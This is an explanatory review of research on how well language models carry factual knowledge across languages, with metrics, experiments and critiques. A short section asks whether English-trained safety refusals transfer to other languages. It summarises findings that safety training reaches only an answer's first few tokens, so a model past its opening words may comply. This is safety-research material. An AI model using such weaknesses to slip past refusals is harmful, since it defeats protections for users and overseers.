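# Shallow cross-lingual knowledge alignment in language models, and whether safety training carries across languages

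## What cross-lingual knowledge alignment means

Cross-lingual knowledge alignment is the degree to which a language model can use the same stored knowledge in every language it handles. This knowledge is parametric, meaning that the model can state it from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without a search engine or a supplied document. If alignment were complete, a model that learned a fact from English text could recall it equally well when asked in Persian or Swahili. Current models are not fully aligned. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a model that gives Ottawa as the capital of Canada in English and Toronto in Chinese. Researchers call the resulting drop in accuracy between languages the cross-lingual gap.

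Correct answers are harder to interpret than wrong ones. For example, a model trained on English and Persian text may correctly say in both languages that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways the model could have reached the Persian answer. It may have learned the fact from Persian text as well as English. It may have learned the fact only from English text and used it to answer in Persian, which is cross-lingual transfer, with English as the source language and Persian as the target language. Or it may have guessed from surface cues, as when a model guesses an Iranian city for someone with a Persian-sounding name.

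Models often guess facts that they appear to have transferred from another language. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) looked for facts that a model got right in a language even though the Wikipedia text it had read in that language never mentioned the fact's subject and object together. Many of the facts they found, such as "Sega owns Sega Sports R&D" and "Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean", can be guessed from the name.

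The route matters because it predicts whether a new fact will carry over to other languages. If a model learns each fact separately in each language, it can recall a fact written down only in English only when asked in English. Bilingual people, by contrast, can usually produce a fact in either language, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, though they recall it more easily in the language in which they learned it.

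### Tokens, scripts and stages of training

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or sometimes single characters from a fixed list. Common strings tend to have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) notes that "Hamburg" is one token in multilingual BERT (mBERT), an early Google model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, while the French "Hambourg" is two, "Ham" and "bourg". Unrelated words such as "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" can also begin with the same token, "Ant", so Liu and colleagues mark a model's whole answer and not just its first token.

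A language's token space is the set of tokens a model uses for that language. English and Spanish share many tokens, especially in names, because both use the Latin script. English and Persian share almost none, so a model has to learn that the two spellings of "Einstein" refer to the same person solely from the contexts in which each appears. Researchers in this area repeatedly ask whether facts can transfer between languages without shared tokens.

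Training happens in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text (mBERT and related models predict hidden tokens instead). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge at this stage. To train a model on several languages, developers can mix them from the start (mixed pretraining) or train a finished model further on text in a new language (continued pretraining).

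A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning trains it further on example requests with good answers so that it does. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to score answers as human judges would, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests, with a refusal as the good answer in instruction tuning and as the better answer in preference tuning.

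English dominates training text because it dominates the web. In mid-August 2026, English was used on 49.5% of websites and Spanish, the next most common language, on 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Those figures count sites, not words, and training data can lean much further toward English. According to Wang and colleagues, English made up 89.7% of the training data for Meta's LLaMA 2, compared with 31.3% for BLOOM, whose builders aimed for a more even spread of languages. Languages with little available text are called low-resource languages.

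Safety data very likely also leans toward English. Someone has to write or grade every example, and the teams that do this have worked mostly in English, as have the researchers whose test sets they use. Developers seldom publish the language mix, so this is an inference.

### Performance, consistency and conductivity

*Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts alignment into three levels. Performance means that a model is similarly accurate in different languages. Consistency means that it gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, for whatever reason. Conductivity means that it can retrieve in one language a fact it learned only in another.

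An invented example shows how much these can differ. Two models each answer ten factual questions in English and in Persian. For Model B, the last column gives the language of the training text that contained each fact.

| Question | Model A, English | Model A, Persian | Model B, English | Model B, Persian | Model B read the fact in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | right | both |
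| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | both |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | both |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | right | both |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | both |
| 6 | right | right | right | wrong | English only |
| 7 | wrong | right | wrong | right | Persian only |
| 8 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | neither |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | neither |
| 10 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | neither |

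Both models score 60% in each language, so we can't tell them apart by accuracy alone. But Model A answers only two questions correctly in both languages, out of ten that it answers correctly in at least one, an overlap of 20%. Model B answers five correctly in both, out of seven that it answers correctly in at least one. Its overlap is 71%, so it looks far better aligned.

The last column shows, however, that all of Model B's consistency comes from being trained on the same five facts in both languages. Only questions 6 and 7 can test whether a fact crosses between languages, because Model B was trained on those facts in only one. It fails both questions, so its conductivity is zero.

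Gao and colleagues measure consistency as the share of right answers in the target language that are also right in English, which for Model B is five out of six, or 83%. A model can score very high on this measure even if it does poorly in the target language. For example, a model that answered only one Persian question correctly would score 100% if it also answered that question correctly in English.

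Real training data makes this confusion easy because famous facts appear in many languages. Gao and colleagues warn that a model may have learned the two versions "correctly but separately". *Skill Issue* (2026) likewise interprets earlier work as showing that facts that look consistent are often stored in the model twice. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore treats transfer and consistency as separate questions.

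Conductivity is the hardest level to measure, because the experimenter has to know what text the model was trained on. The experimenter can invent facts that no text contains and train the model on them in one language only, or delete real facts from the training text. Even then, a wrong answer in Persian may only mean that the model is bad at Persian, so a fair test needs a separate check of basic language ability.

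Gao and colleagues used invented facts and found that multilingual training improved the upper levels of alignment but left conductivity close to zero. "Shallow" in their title refers to which measurements improved, not to the layers of the network or the difficulty of the facts.

### Fact probes before 2024

The measurements that led up to this work began with fill-in-the-blank tests of English models, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___". *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) extended these tests to 23 languages. Accuracy was under 15% even in well-resourced languages and under 5% in some others. Half of the facts that mBERT predicted correctly were correct in only one language, and even English and Dutch, the most similar pair, shared just 34% of their correct answers. When prompted for the developer of Tencent QQ, a Chinese messaging service, mBERT produced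 "QQ" in English but the correct answer, Tencent, in Chinese. Only 3% of the correctly predicted facts were correct in more than five languages, and most of those were guessable because the answer was already part of the name in the question.

Kassner and colleagues covered 53 languages a year later and found that the language of the question biased the answer towards countries where it is spoken. When they asked mBERT where the same set of things had originated, its most frequent answer was Japan in English, Italy in Italian, Germany in German and the Netherlands in Dutch. Taking a majority vote across languages raised accuracy from 35.0% (English alone) to 41.1%. Part of that gain presumably comes from national biases cancelling out, but a vote could hardly help if the model drew on the same knowledge in every language.

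These tests counted only correct answers, so a model that was weak in one language looked inconsistent almost by definition. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, wanted a measure that did not depend on accuracy. For each question they had the model rank a list of *N* candidate answers in both languages, and compared the two rankings:

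$$\text{RankC} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

Here *P@j* is the share of the top *j* candidates that the two rankings have in common, and the weights are largest for agreement near the top. The final score is the average over all questions. Suppose the question is where Steve Jobs worked, and the model ranks Apple, Google, Nintendo in English but Google, Apple, Nintendo in Hungarian. The top answers differ, so *P@1* is 0. The top two and the top three contain the same names, so *P@2* and *P@3* are both 1. With weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score for this question is roughly 0.33. The score does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

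By the formula, two random orderings of ten candidates would score about 16% on average, rather than zero. Qi and colleagues used lists of nearly ten candidates, and the lowest average they report is 25%, for a BLOOM model with three billion parameters. Researchers still use the measure, for instance in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). However, Oji and colleagues use the same name for a figure they describe as a Spearman rank correlation, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

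Making BLOOM five times larger improved its accuracy but added only two points of consistency. The BLOOM models tested are tiny by today's standards, but *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) finds much the same pattern at larger sizes. Accuracy rises with size, yet several models with more than 20 billion parameters still do noticeably better in some languages than in others.

Language pairs that shared more tokens tended to be more consistent. Across 53 languages, the correlation between a pair's consistency and its vocabulary overlap was between 0.69 and 0.74, depending on the model, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for how closely the languages are related. Russian and Ukrainian share most of their tokens and were BLOOM's most consistent pair. But when asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian, and those two questions had few tokens in common.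 Qi and colleagues concluded that facts may spread "in a rather shallow way", through shared pieces of words rather than a representation of meaning common to all languages. This is a claim about mechanism and differs from Gao and colleagues' later use of "shallow". The evidence for it is only correlational. Speakers of languages that spell names alike often write about the same people, so double learning could produce some of the same pattern.

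A small experiment in the same study avoids that problem. Qi and colleagues edited BLOOM's weights to insert false facts in English, such as that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. The model was unlikely to have learned these from training text in any language, so their appearance in another language would point to transfer from English. When the edited model had to choose between Apple and Microsoft, Microsoft received 88% of the combined score in Spanish and 76% in Vietnamese, both of which had high consistency with English. It received 19% in Hungarian and 9% in Greek, which had low consistency with English. The test covered six facts, all with names that used the same tokens in every language, and editing weights is not the same as learning from text. Still, the results suggest that transfer can happen between some pairs of languages, and that consistency may help predict which.

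### From facts to refusals

Safety researchers use "shallow" in another sense. Xiangyu Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024; not the Jirui Qi of the 2023 consistency study) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that gets past its opening words without refusing may well go on to comply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training schedule whose effect extends further into the answer. Depth here means how far into an answer the training reaches, not how well it carries across languages, and a model could have either without the other.

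Developers who train refusals mostly in English rely on those refusals carrying over to other languages, even if facts do not. Refusals may transfer more easily than facts, because a fact ties one particular name to another, whereas a refusal is a single habit that applies to a whole class of requests. Pretraining may also have already taught the model, in each language separately, what a harmful request looks like. However, the model still has to recognise harm in languages it understands badly. Transfer is also as hard to confirm for refusals as for facts, since a model that refuses in Persian may simply have seen Persian refusals in training. Low conductivity for facts therefore does not show whether refusals transfer. Finding out requires experiments on safety behaviour itself, preferably ones in which the researchers know which languages the safety training used.

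## The 2024 experiment with invented facts

Gao and colleagues presented their study at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024. Their framework, CLiKA (Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment), tests a model on the same multiple-choice questions in ten languages: English, German, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Japanese. The questions come in three sets: Basic, Factual and Fictional.

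The Basic set tests a model's general ability in a language. It has 1,500 commonsense questions per language, such as whether an item came in bubble wrap because it was fragile or because it was small. People rarely write such things down, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

The Factual set has 380 questions per language about the real world, each with four options. Of these, 200 ask which administrative division a city belongs to, and 180 ask for the year of a historical figure's birth or death. The cities and people come in equal numbers from countries that speak each of the ten languages, except that there are no historical figures for Hebrew. At least one question is easy to guess, because it asks which division of Egypt Alexandria is in and the right option is "Alexandria Governorate".

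This set measures performance and consistency. Measuring conductivity requires the invented facts in the Fictional set, because nobody knows in which language a model learned a real fact such as where Alexandria is.

### Teaching models about places that don't exist

ChatGPT made up English names for 400 places and 20 continents and translated them into the other nine languages. The researchers randomly assigned 20 places to each continent. They trained each model on English and one other language at a time, so a test of German involved no Chinese.

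Take German, and suppose that the place "Lunar Enclave" lies on the continent "Mythosia". The German names are "Lunarenklave" and "Mythosien". The training data had three parts:

1. Requests to translate all 420 names from English into German, each in ten wordings (4,200 examples).
2. English questions about which continent each of the 400 places is on, with answers, again in ten wordings (4,000 examples).
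3. The same questions and answers in German, but for only half of the places (2,000 examples). These gave the model practice in answering such questions in German.

The test then asked in German about the other half.

| | First 200 places | Other 200 places |
|---|---|---|
| Names, English to German | trained | trained |
| Continent, in English | trained | trained |
| Continent, in German | trained | **tested** |

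If Lunar Enclave is in the second half, the model has learned that it lies on Mythosia and what both names are in German, but it has never read a German sentence about where Lunarenklave is. A person who remembered all three facts could easily work out the answer.

For most of these runs, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training small matrices added alongside them. The model trained on the examples three times. At test time it could produce only one of the permitted answers, so it could not write out any reasoning first. Random guessing among the 20 continents would be correct 5% of the time.

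### The three scores

Performance is a rescaled accuracy (RA). It corrects for guessing and uses ChatGPT's accuracy in English as a yardstick for how hard the questions are:

$$\text{RA} = \frac{\max(A - A_r,\ 0)}{\max(A_g - A_r,\ 0)}$$

Here *A* is the model's accuracy, *A<sub>r</sub>* the accuracy of random guessing and *A<sub>g</sub>* ChatGPT's accuracy in English. Suppose ChatGPT answers 85% of a set of four-option questions correctly in English, and another model answers 55% correctly in Chinese. Guessing would give 25%, so the second model scores (55 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.5. The published tables multiply scores by 100, so this score would appear as 50. A model that beats ChatGPT's English accuracy scores above 100.

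Consistency is the overlap with English (en-CO), the share of right answers in language *X* that the model also gets right in English:

$$\text{en-CO}(X) = \frac{n_{\text{en},X}}{n_X}$$

If a model answers 110 city questions correctly in Chinese and 99 of those correctly in English too, its overlap is 99 / 110 = 0.90.

Conductivity is the cross-retrieval ratio (XRR), which comes from the invented places. It takes the facts that the model gets right in English, finds the share that it also gets right in the other language, and subtracts the share expected from guessing:

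$$\text{XRR}(X) = \max\left(\frac{n_{\text{en},X}}{n_{\text{en}}} - A_r,\ 0\right)$$

LLaMA 2 scored 0.0153 in Chinese. That is consistent with it answering 13 questions correctly in Chinese out of the 199 it answered correctly in English, since 13 / 199 is 0.0653 and subtracting 0.05 leaves 0.0153.

Gao and colleagues write that this ratio can exceed 1, but under their formula it can't. The facts that a model gets right in both languages are a subset of those it gets right in English, so the fraction is at most 1, and the subtraction lowers the maximum score to 0.95. The error doesn't affect the results, because no model scored near that. Because of the subtraction, a ratio of 0.13 means that the model retrieved 18% of the facts.

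### Better scores in Chinese, but no better transfer

The main comparison covers five foundation models (models without instruction tuning), each with 13 billion parameters, that differ in their Chinese training. LLaMA, Meta's first model of that name, had essentially no deliberate Chinese training. LLaMA 2 and a Chinese company's model, Baichuan 2, had Chinese in their training data from the start. Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-LLaMA 2 are versions of Meta's models that other developers trained further on Chinese text.

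| Model | Chinese training | Factual score, English | Factual score, Chinese | Overlap with English | Cross-retrieval, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | almost none | 79.3 | 7.5 | 0.83 | 0.000 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | continued | 44.2 | 13.0 | 0.86 | 0.020 |
| LLaMA 2 | mixed | 91.6 | 40.4 | 0.96 | 0.015 |
| Chinese-LLaMA 2 | mixed, then continued | 79.8 | 45.9 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| Baichuan 2 | mixed | 86.3 | 65.8 | 0.94 | 0.000 |

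From LLaMA to LLaMA 2, the Chinese factual score rises from 7.5 to 40.4 and the overlap from 0.83 to 0.96, but cross-retrieval rises only from 0 to 0.015, which is probably noise. A model that guessed on all 199 questions would get about ten right on average, and 13 or more about one time in five. The five scores in the last column range from the equivalent of ten or fewer right answers to about 14, and Baichuan 2, the model with the best Chinese, is at the bottom of that range.

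Gao and colleagues call this pattern shallow. Because so little knowledge passes between languages in the test with invented places, they think the high overlap more likely comes from training text in the other language that contains the same facts as the English text.

Scores were higher in languages closer to English. When the researchers tested three instruction-tuned models in all nine languages, LLaMA 2-Chat scored between 0.08 and 0.12 in German, French, Italian and Polish, but 0.005 or less in Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Japanese and Chinese. BLOOMZ, a tuned version of BLOOM, scored 0.135 in French and 0.066 in Polish, but 0.01 or less in the same five non-Latin-script languages. All these scores are low, but most of those in Latin-script languages are clearly above chance.

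One likely reason is that some languages spell the names much as English does. The continent "Veridica" has the same name in Italian and is "Veridika" in German, so a model that can answer in English has little left to translate. The Chinese names mostly translate the meaning, so Mythosia becomes something like "land of myth". The third model, Vicuna, doesn't fit this account. It scored 0.13 in German and 0.08 in each of Russian, Arabic and Japanese, but 0.02 or less in French, Italian and Polish. The study gives one score per model and language, with no error bars, so it's hard to know how much these differences mean.

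### Continued against mixed pretraining

Gao and colleagues recommend mixing languages from the start rather than adding one later. Continued training on Chinese raised Chinese-LLaMA's factual score in Chinese by only 5.5 points. Its score in English fell from 79.3 to 44.2, and its average in the other eight languages fell from 42.2 to 15.4. Chinese-LLaMA 2 had a similar but smaller tradeoff. They also write that continued pretraining harms basic ability "even in Chinese". Chinese-LLaMA 2's Basic score in Chinese did fall, from 43.6 to 32.3, but Chinese-LLaMA's rose from 16.0 to 21.1.

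The comparison is confounded because the developers changed more than the language of the text. To build Chinese-LLaMA, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, enlarged LLaMA's vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 49,953, because the original covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters and broke the rest into bytes. The model had to learn what these thousands of new tokens meant. They also used LoRA, and in the 13-billion-parameter version they trained only about 4% of the parameters. Losses in English may come from any of these changes, or simply from long training on Chinese text, so they don't show that adding a language late must do damage.

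### Instruction tuning

To study instruction tuning, Gao and colleagues compare two pairs of models. Alpaca and BayLing both start from LLaMA, but Alpaca's 52,000 examples are all in English, while BayLing's include Chinese, German and translation tasks. LLaMA 2-Chat and Vicuna v1.5 both start from LLaMA 2. Gao and colleagues infer that Meta tuned LLaMA 2-Chat mainly on English. Vicuna's developers used 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users around the world. The table shows how each model changed from its foundation model.

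| Model | Basic, Chinese | Factual, English | Factual, Chinese | Overlap, Chinese | Cross-retrieval, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (English) | +6.7 | −2.0 | −3.0 | +0.080 | 0.000 |
| BayLing (multilingual) | +22.4 | −13.7 | +2.1 | +0.046 | 0.000 |
| LLaMA 2-Chat (English) | −19.0 | −10.9 | −15.1 | −0.020 | −0.015 |
| Vicuna v1.5 (multilingual) | +8.2 | −7.9 | −11.1 | +0.012 | −0.015 |

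Multilingual tuning clearly helps with basic Chinese, but it does not improve cross-retrieval, which was near zero before tuning and is about zero afterwards in all four models. Overlap changes slightly, with the largest gain in Alpaca, which had no Chinese examples.

The paper also concludes that multilingual tuning reduces a model's factual knowledge less than English-only tuning does. This holds for Chinese within each pair of models. But BayLing lost 13.7 points in English and an average of 9.7 in the eight remaining languages, whereas Alpaca lost 2.0 in English and gained 3.1 in the others. The LLaMA 2 pair fits the claim better, but its two models differ in method as well as language, because Meta also used reinforcement learning from human feedback on LLaMA 2-Chat.

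### German and other checks

Chinese is very different from English, so Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison in German. Continued pretraining again did badly. LeoLM, a version of LLaMA 2 that its developers trained further on German, scored 41.9 on the factual questions in German, about half of LLaMA 2's 82.5. Its cross-retrieval ratio was 0.058, against 0.060 for LLaMA 2. Instruction tuning did better than it had in Chinese, with ratios of 0.08 for LLaMA 2-Chat and 0.13 for Vicuna. Vicuna's ratio is equivalent to about 36 right answers where guessing would give ten. Gao and colleagues fairly call this unsatisfactory for a language like German, but some knowledge did transfer.

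They also checked whether their training method was to blame. LoRA changes only part of a model, and in the main runs they had applied it only to the attention blocks, which move information between positions in a text. Applying it to every block of LLaMA raised the French ratio from 0.095 to 0.185. Fine-tuning all the weights of a smaller, seven-billion-parameter LLaMA raised French from 0.145 to 0.195 and Polish from 0.125 to 0.185, but lowered German from 0.125 to 0.06. The Chinese ratio stayed at zero throughout.

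The researchers also worried about the direction of the translation examples. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which is called the reversal curse. The training examples translated Lunar Enclave into German as Lunarenklave, but the test started from Lunarenklave. So the researchers added an equal number of translations back into English. In LLaMA 2, the German ratio rose from 0.06 to 0.08, while French fell from 0.13 to 0.08 and Chinese from 0.015 to zero.

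The most informative check replaced continents with founding years. A year looks the same in every language, so the model no longer has to translate its answer. LLaMA 2-Chat's German ratio rose to 0.26, more than three times its score on the continent task, while Chinese stayed at about 0.01. Gao and colleagues mention this small experiment only in their limitations section, as evidence that low conductivity persists on easier questions. The Chinese result supports this, but the German result suggests that much of the failure on the main task came from the task's difficulty.

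### Overlap needs a baseline

The argument relies heavily on high overlap with English, the result it is meant to explain. But a model can have high overlap even if its answers in the two languages are unrelated. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 questions right in English. If its results in Chinese are independent of those, about 90% of the questions it gets right in Chinese will also be ones it got right in English, because it got 90% of all the questions right in English. The baseline for overlap is therefore the model's accuracy in English.

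The study doesn't give raw English accuracy, or the ChatGPT figure needed to work it out, but the rescaled scores do set a limit. Even if ChatGPT had answered every question correctly, LLaMA's English score of 79.3 would correspond to a raw accuracy of 84%. Its overlap in Chinese was 83%. So LLaMA's overlap may be no higher than chance agreement would make it, which is what we'd expect from a model that was mostly guessing in Chinese. (By the same calculation, its raw accuracy in Chinese was at most 31%, on questions with four options.)

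For LLaMA 2, the limit is 94% and the overlap is 96%, so there is some agreement beyond the baseline. But much of the rise in overlap from one model to the other comes from LLaMA 2 being better at English. If ChatGPT's accuracy was between 80% and 100%, better English alone would account for roughly seven to nine of the 13 points.

Overlap above the baseline doesn't have to come from shared knowledge either. Some questions, like the one about Alexandria, are easier than others in any language. Chinese-LLaMA, the weakest model in English, has the largest excess, with an overlap of 86% and an English accuracy of at most 58%. This may be because a weak model tends to favour the same option letter whatever the language. If the options come in the same order, it will then get the same questions right in each language.

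This weakens the contrast between high consistency and low conductivity, because some of the apparent consistency was not real. It does not show that knowledge flows freely between languages. It also matters when evaluating attempts to improve cross-lingual alignment. *CrossIn* (2024), for example, reports a tuning method that raises accuracy and consistency, but consistency may rise partly because accuracy does.

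### How little Chinese LLaMA 2 had read

The experiment uses LLaMA to represent training without Chinese and LLaMA 2 to represent training with it, but the two models also differ in many other ways. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports filtering non-English pages out of the web data and adding Wikipedia in 20 languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on one trillion tokens. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports training on two trillion tokens, with a different mix of sources and extra weight on the most factual ones. Chinese made up 0.13% of the documents.

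LLaMA 2 had better general training than LLaMA and only a little Chinese data. Its factual score also rose by 12 points in English and by an average of 14 points in the eight other languages, five of which were already in LLaMA's Wikipedia data. Some of the 33-point gain in Chinese must have the same causes as these gains.

If Chinese documents were about as long as the rest, LLaMA 2 was trained on roughly 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. Cui and colleagues give an example in which the tokenizer used by both Meta models needs 35 tokens for a 28-character sentence. At that rate, 2.6 billion tokens is about 6 GB of text. Chinese-LLaMA was trained on 120 GB, around 20 times as much, but scored 13.0 on the factual questions in Chinese, compared with 40.4 for LLaMA 2.

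The amount of Chinese text can't explain that difference. Mixed training may be far more efficient, or LLaMA 2 may have answered some of the Chinese questions with knowledge from English text, which the authors argue hardly happens.

The German results raise the same suspicion. German made up 0.17% of LLaMA 2's documents, barely more than Chinese, yet the model's factual score in German was 82.5, or 90% of its English score. It seems unlikely that the model learned nearly all of those facts a second time from so little German. Many names are spelled alike in both languages, and the answers to the questions about people are years, so an English sentence about someone's birth could supply the German answer almost token for token. The invented places have translated names, which removes most of this help. Cross-retrieval may therefore understate how much real knowledge crosses between languages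 that share a script.

*Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) notes that neither Arabic nor Hebrew appears in Meta's list of languages that make up at least 0.005% of the LLaMA 2 data. A result of zero for LLaMA 2-Chat in Hebrew may therefore only mean that the model is very weak in Hebrew.

Baichuan 2 and BLOOMZ, unlike LLaMA 2, were not short of Chinese training data. *Baichuan 2* (2023) reports that the model was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that its makers didn't publish the language mix, but the model is strong in both English and Chinese. Chinese is also one of the main languages in BLOOM's training data. Baichuan 2 and BLOOMZ still scored zero on cross-retrieval into Chinese, which makes them better evidence for the 2024 paper's claim.

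### Two steps at once

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires two translation steps, one for the name of the place and one for the name of the continent. Between these, the model also has to recall which continent the place is on. It has to do all this without writing out the steps, using facts it has only just learned.

Models struggle to combine separately learned facts even in a single language. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts in English, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance,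 even though their training included the combined answers for 450 other cases. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' models had seen half of the places in both languages.

Accuracy rose to about 20% when the model had already learned one of the two facts in pretraining, for example who created a programming language. In the test with invented places, every fact in the chain came from fine-tuning, so the test matches the version in which models fail completely. Pretraining doesn't reliably produce the skill either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that it barely emerges in models with eight billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

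A Chinese score of zero could mean either that the model can't carry a fact from English into Chinese or that it can't chain new facts together in any language. The founding-year check doesn't separate these explanations, because the model still has to get from the Chinese name to the English one and from there to the year. Gao and colleagues didn't run an all-English control, which would have helped. Each place could have had a second invented English name, with the location taught under the first name and tested under the second. If models failed that test as badly as the Chinese one, language would not be the obstacle.

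This seems to me the most serious problem with the experiment.

It is more relevant to the size of the effect than to its direction, because the gap between German and Chinese on the same task still needs an explanation, and similar spelling is the obvious candidate.

### New facts, old models

The ratio also lacks a baseline in the target language. It divides by the number of facts the model gets right in English, and the English test questions had appeared word for word in training. It would be fairer to compare against the model's accuracy in Chinese on places it learned about in Chinese. The first 200 places could have provided this baseline, but the study reports no score for them. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, make the general point that absolute accuracy mixes up transfer with ability in the target language.

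Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may also behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. Each English fact appeared as a question and answer in ten wordings, each repeated three times. In pretraining, a real fact appears in news stories, encyclopedias and lists, next to other facts about the same thing, and a model has far longer to connect it with what it has learned in other languages.

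All of the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the largest with a published cross-retrieval ratio has 13 billion parameters. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

The basic finding has held up better than these weaknesses might suggest. Gaber and colleagues put invented facts into pretraining itself and found very little transfer between English and Arabic. Oji and colleagues removed real facts from the Persian text and found very limited transfer of those facts from English to Persian.

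## Experiments that control what the model reads in pretraining

Gao and colleagues tested models that others had already trained. Such a test can show that a fact learned in English is unavailable in Chinese, but not which stage of training caused the problem. English and Chinese also differ in script, grammar and subject matter, so even a clean measurement of poor transfer gives little evidence about its cause.

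To get further, researchers need to know what a model read, and preferably to decide it.

### Following facts through one training run

The developers of the language model OLMo published its training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Liu and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter version on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using checkpoints from the first 400,000 training steps (about 1.7 trillion tokens). They estimated how often each fact had appeared in the training text by counting the documents that contained both its subject and its answer, such as the Chinese words for France and Paris.

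Frequency explained most of the results. At the last checkpoint, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93 across all the languages. English accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and hardly rose afterwards. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off earlier, typically within 2,000 steps, while French, Spanish and Catalan kept improving. Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, also kept improving. Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet, stopped early. Sharing a script with English therefore seemed to matter more than being related to it.

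The model also knew some facts that were rare in the language of the question. To identify these, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated right from wrong answers in each language, then examined the right answers below it. They attribute most of these to transfer from English early in training. As evidence, they show that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong.

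However, some cutoffs were high, at 3,485 documents in Arabic and 3,068 in Turkish, compared with 108 in English. A model could easily have learned a fact from 3,000 Arabic documents alone. The apparent transfers were also most common for relations with few possible answers, such as someone's religion or a country's continent, which are the easiest to guess. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that establishing causes would require deliberately changing the training text.

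### Planting facts at known rates

Gaber and colleagues trained models from scratch on text that contained invented facts. They wrote 64 templates and had Google's Gemini model produce 32 facts from each, for a total of 2,048. In one, Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks, and in another, a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles.

Real facts appear in many wordings, so another model wrote 200 to 300 short passages about each invented fact in each language, in styles such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. The researchers spelled the invented names in each language's script so that the English and Arabic versions shared no tokens. For testing, they made five four-option multiple-choice questions per fact in each language and kept them out of the training text.

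They then split the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in English and the same options in Arabic. One group, for example, appeared about 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. Another appeared in neither language, which showed how well the model could guess.

The rest of the training data was ordinary web text, half in English and half in Arabic. The Arabic was a machine translation of an English collection, but the researchers made sure that no document appeared in both languages. Most of their models had 360 million parameters and were trained on about 7.2 billion tokens. A few had seven billion parameters and were trained on about 140 billion tokens.

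### What a foreign exposure is worth

To measure transfer from Arabic to English, Gaber and colleagues fitted a straight-line relationship between the model's accuracy on the English questions about a fact and the number of times it had read the fact in each language:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{en}} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{en}} N_{\text{en}} + \beta_{\text{ar}} N_{\text{ar}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *N*<sub>en</sub> and *N*<sub>ar</sub> are the numbers of exposures in English and Arabic, *α* is the accuracy without any exposure, and *ε* is the error. Each *β* is the accuracy gained per exposure. The cross-lingual equivalence score compares the two gains:

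$$\text{CL}_{\text{eq}}(\text{ar} \to \text{en}) = 100 \times \frac{\beta_{\text{ar}}}{\beta_{\text{en}}}$$

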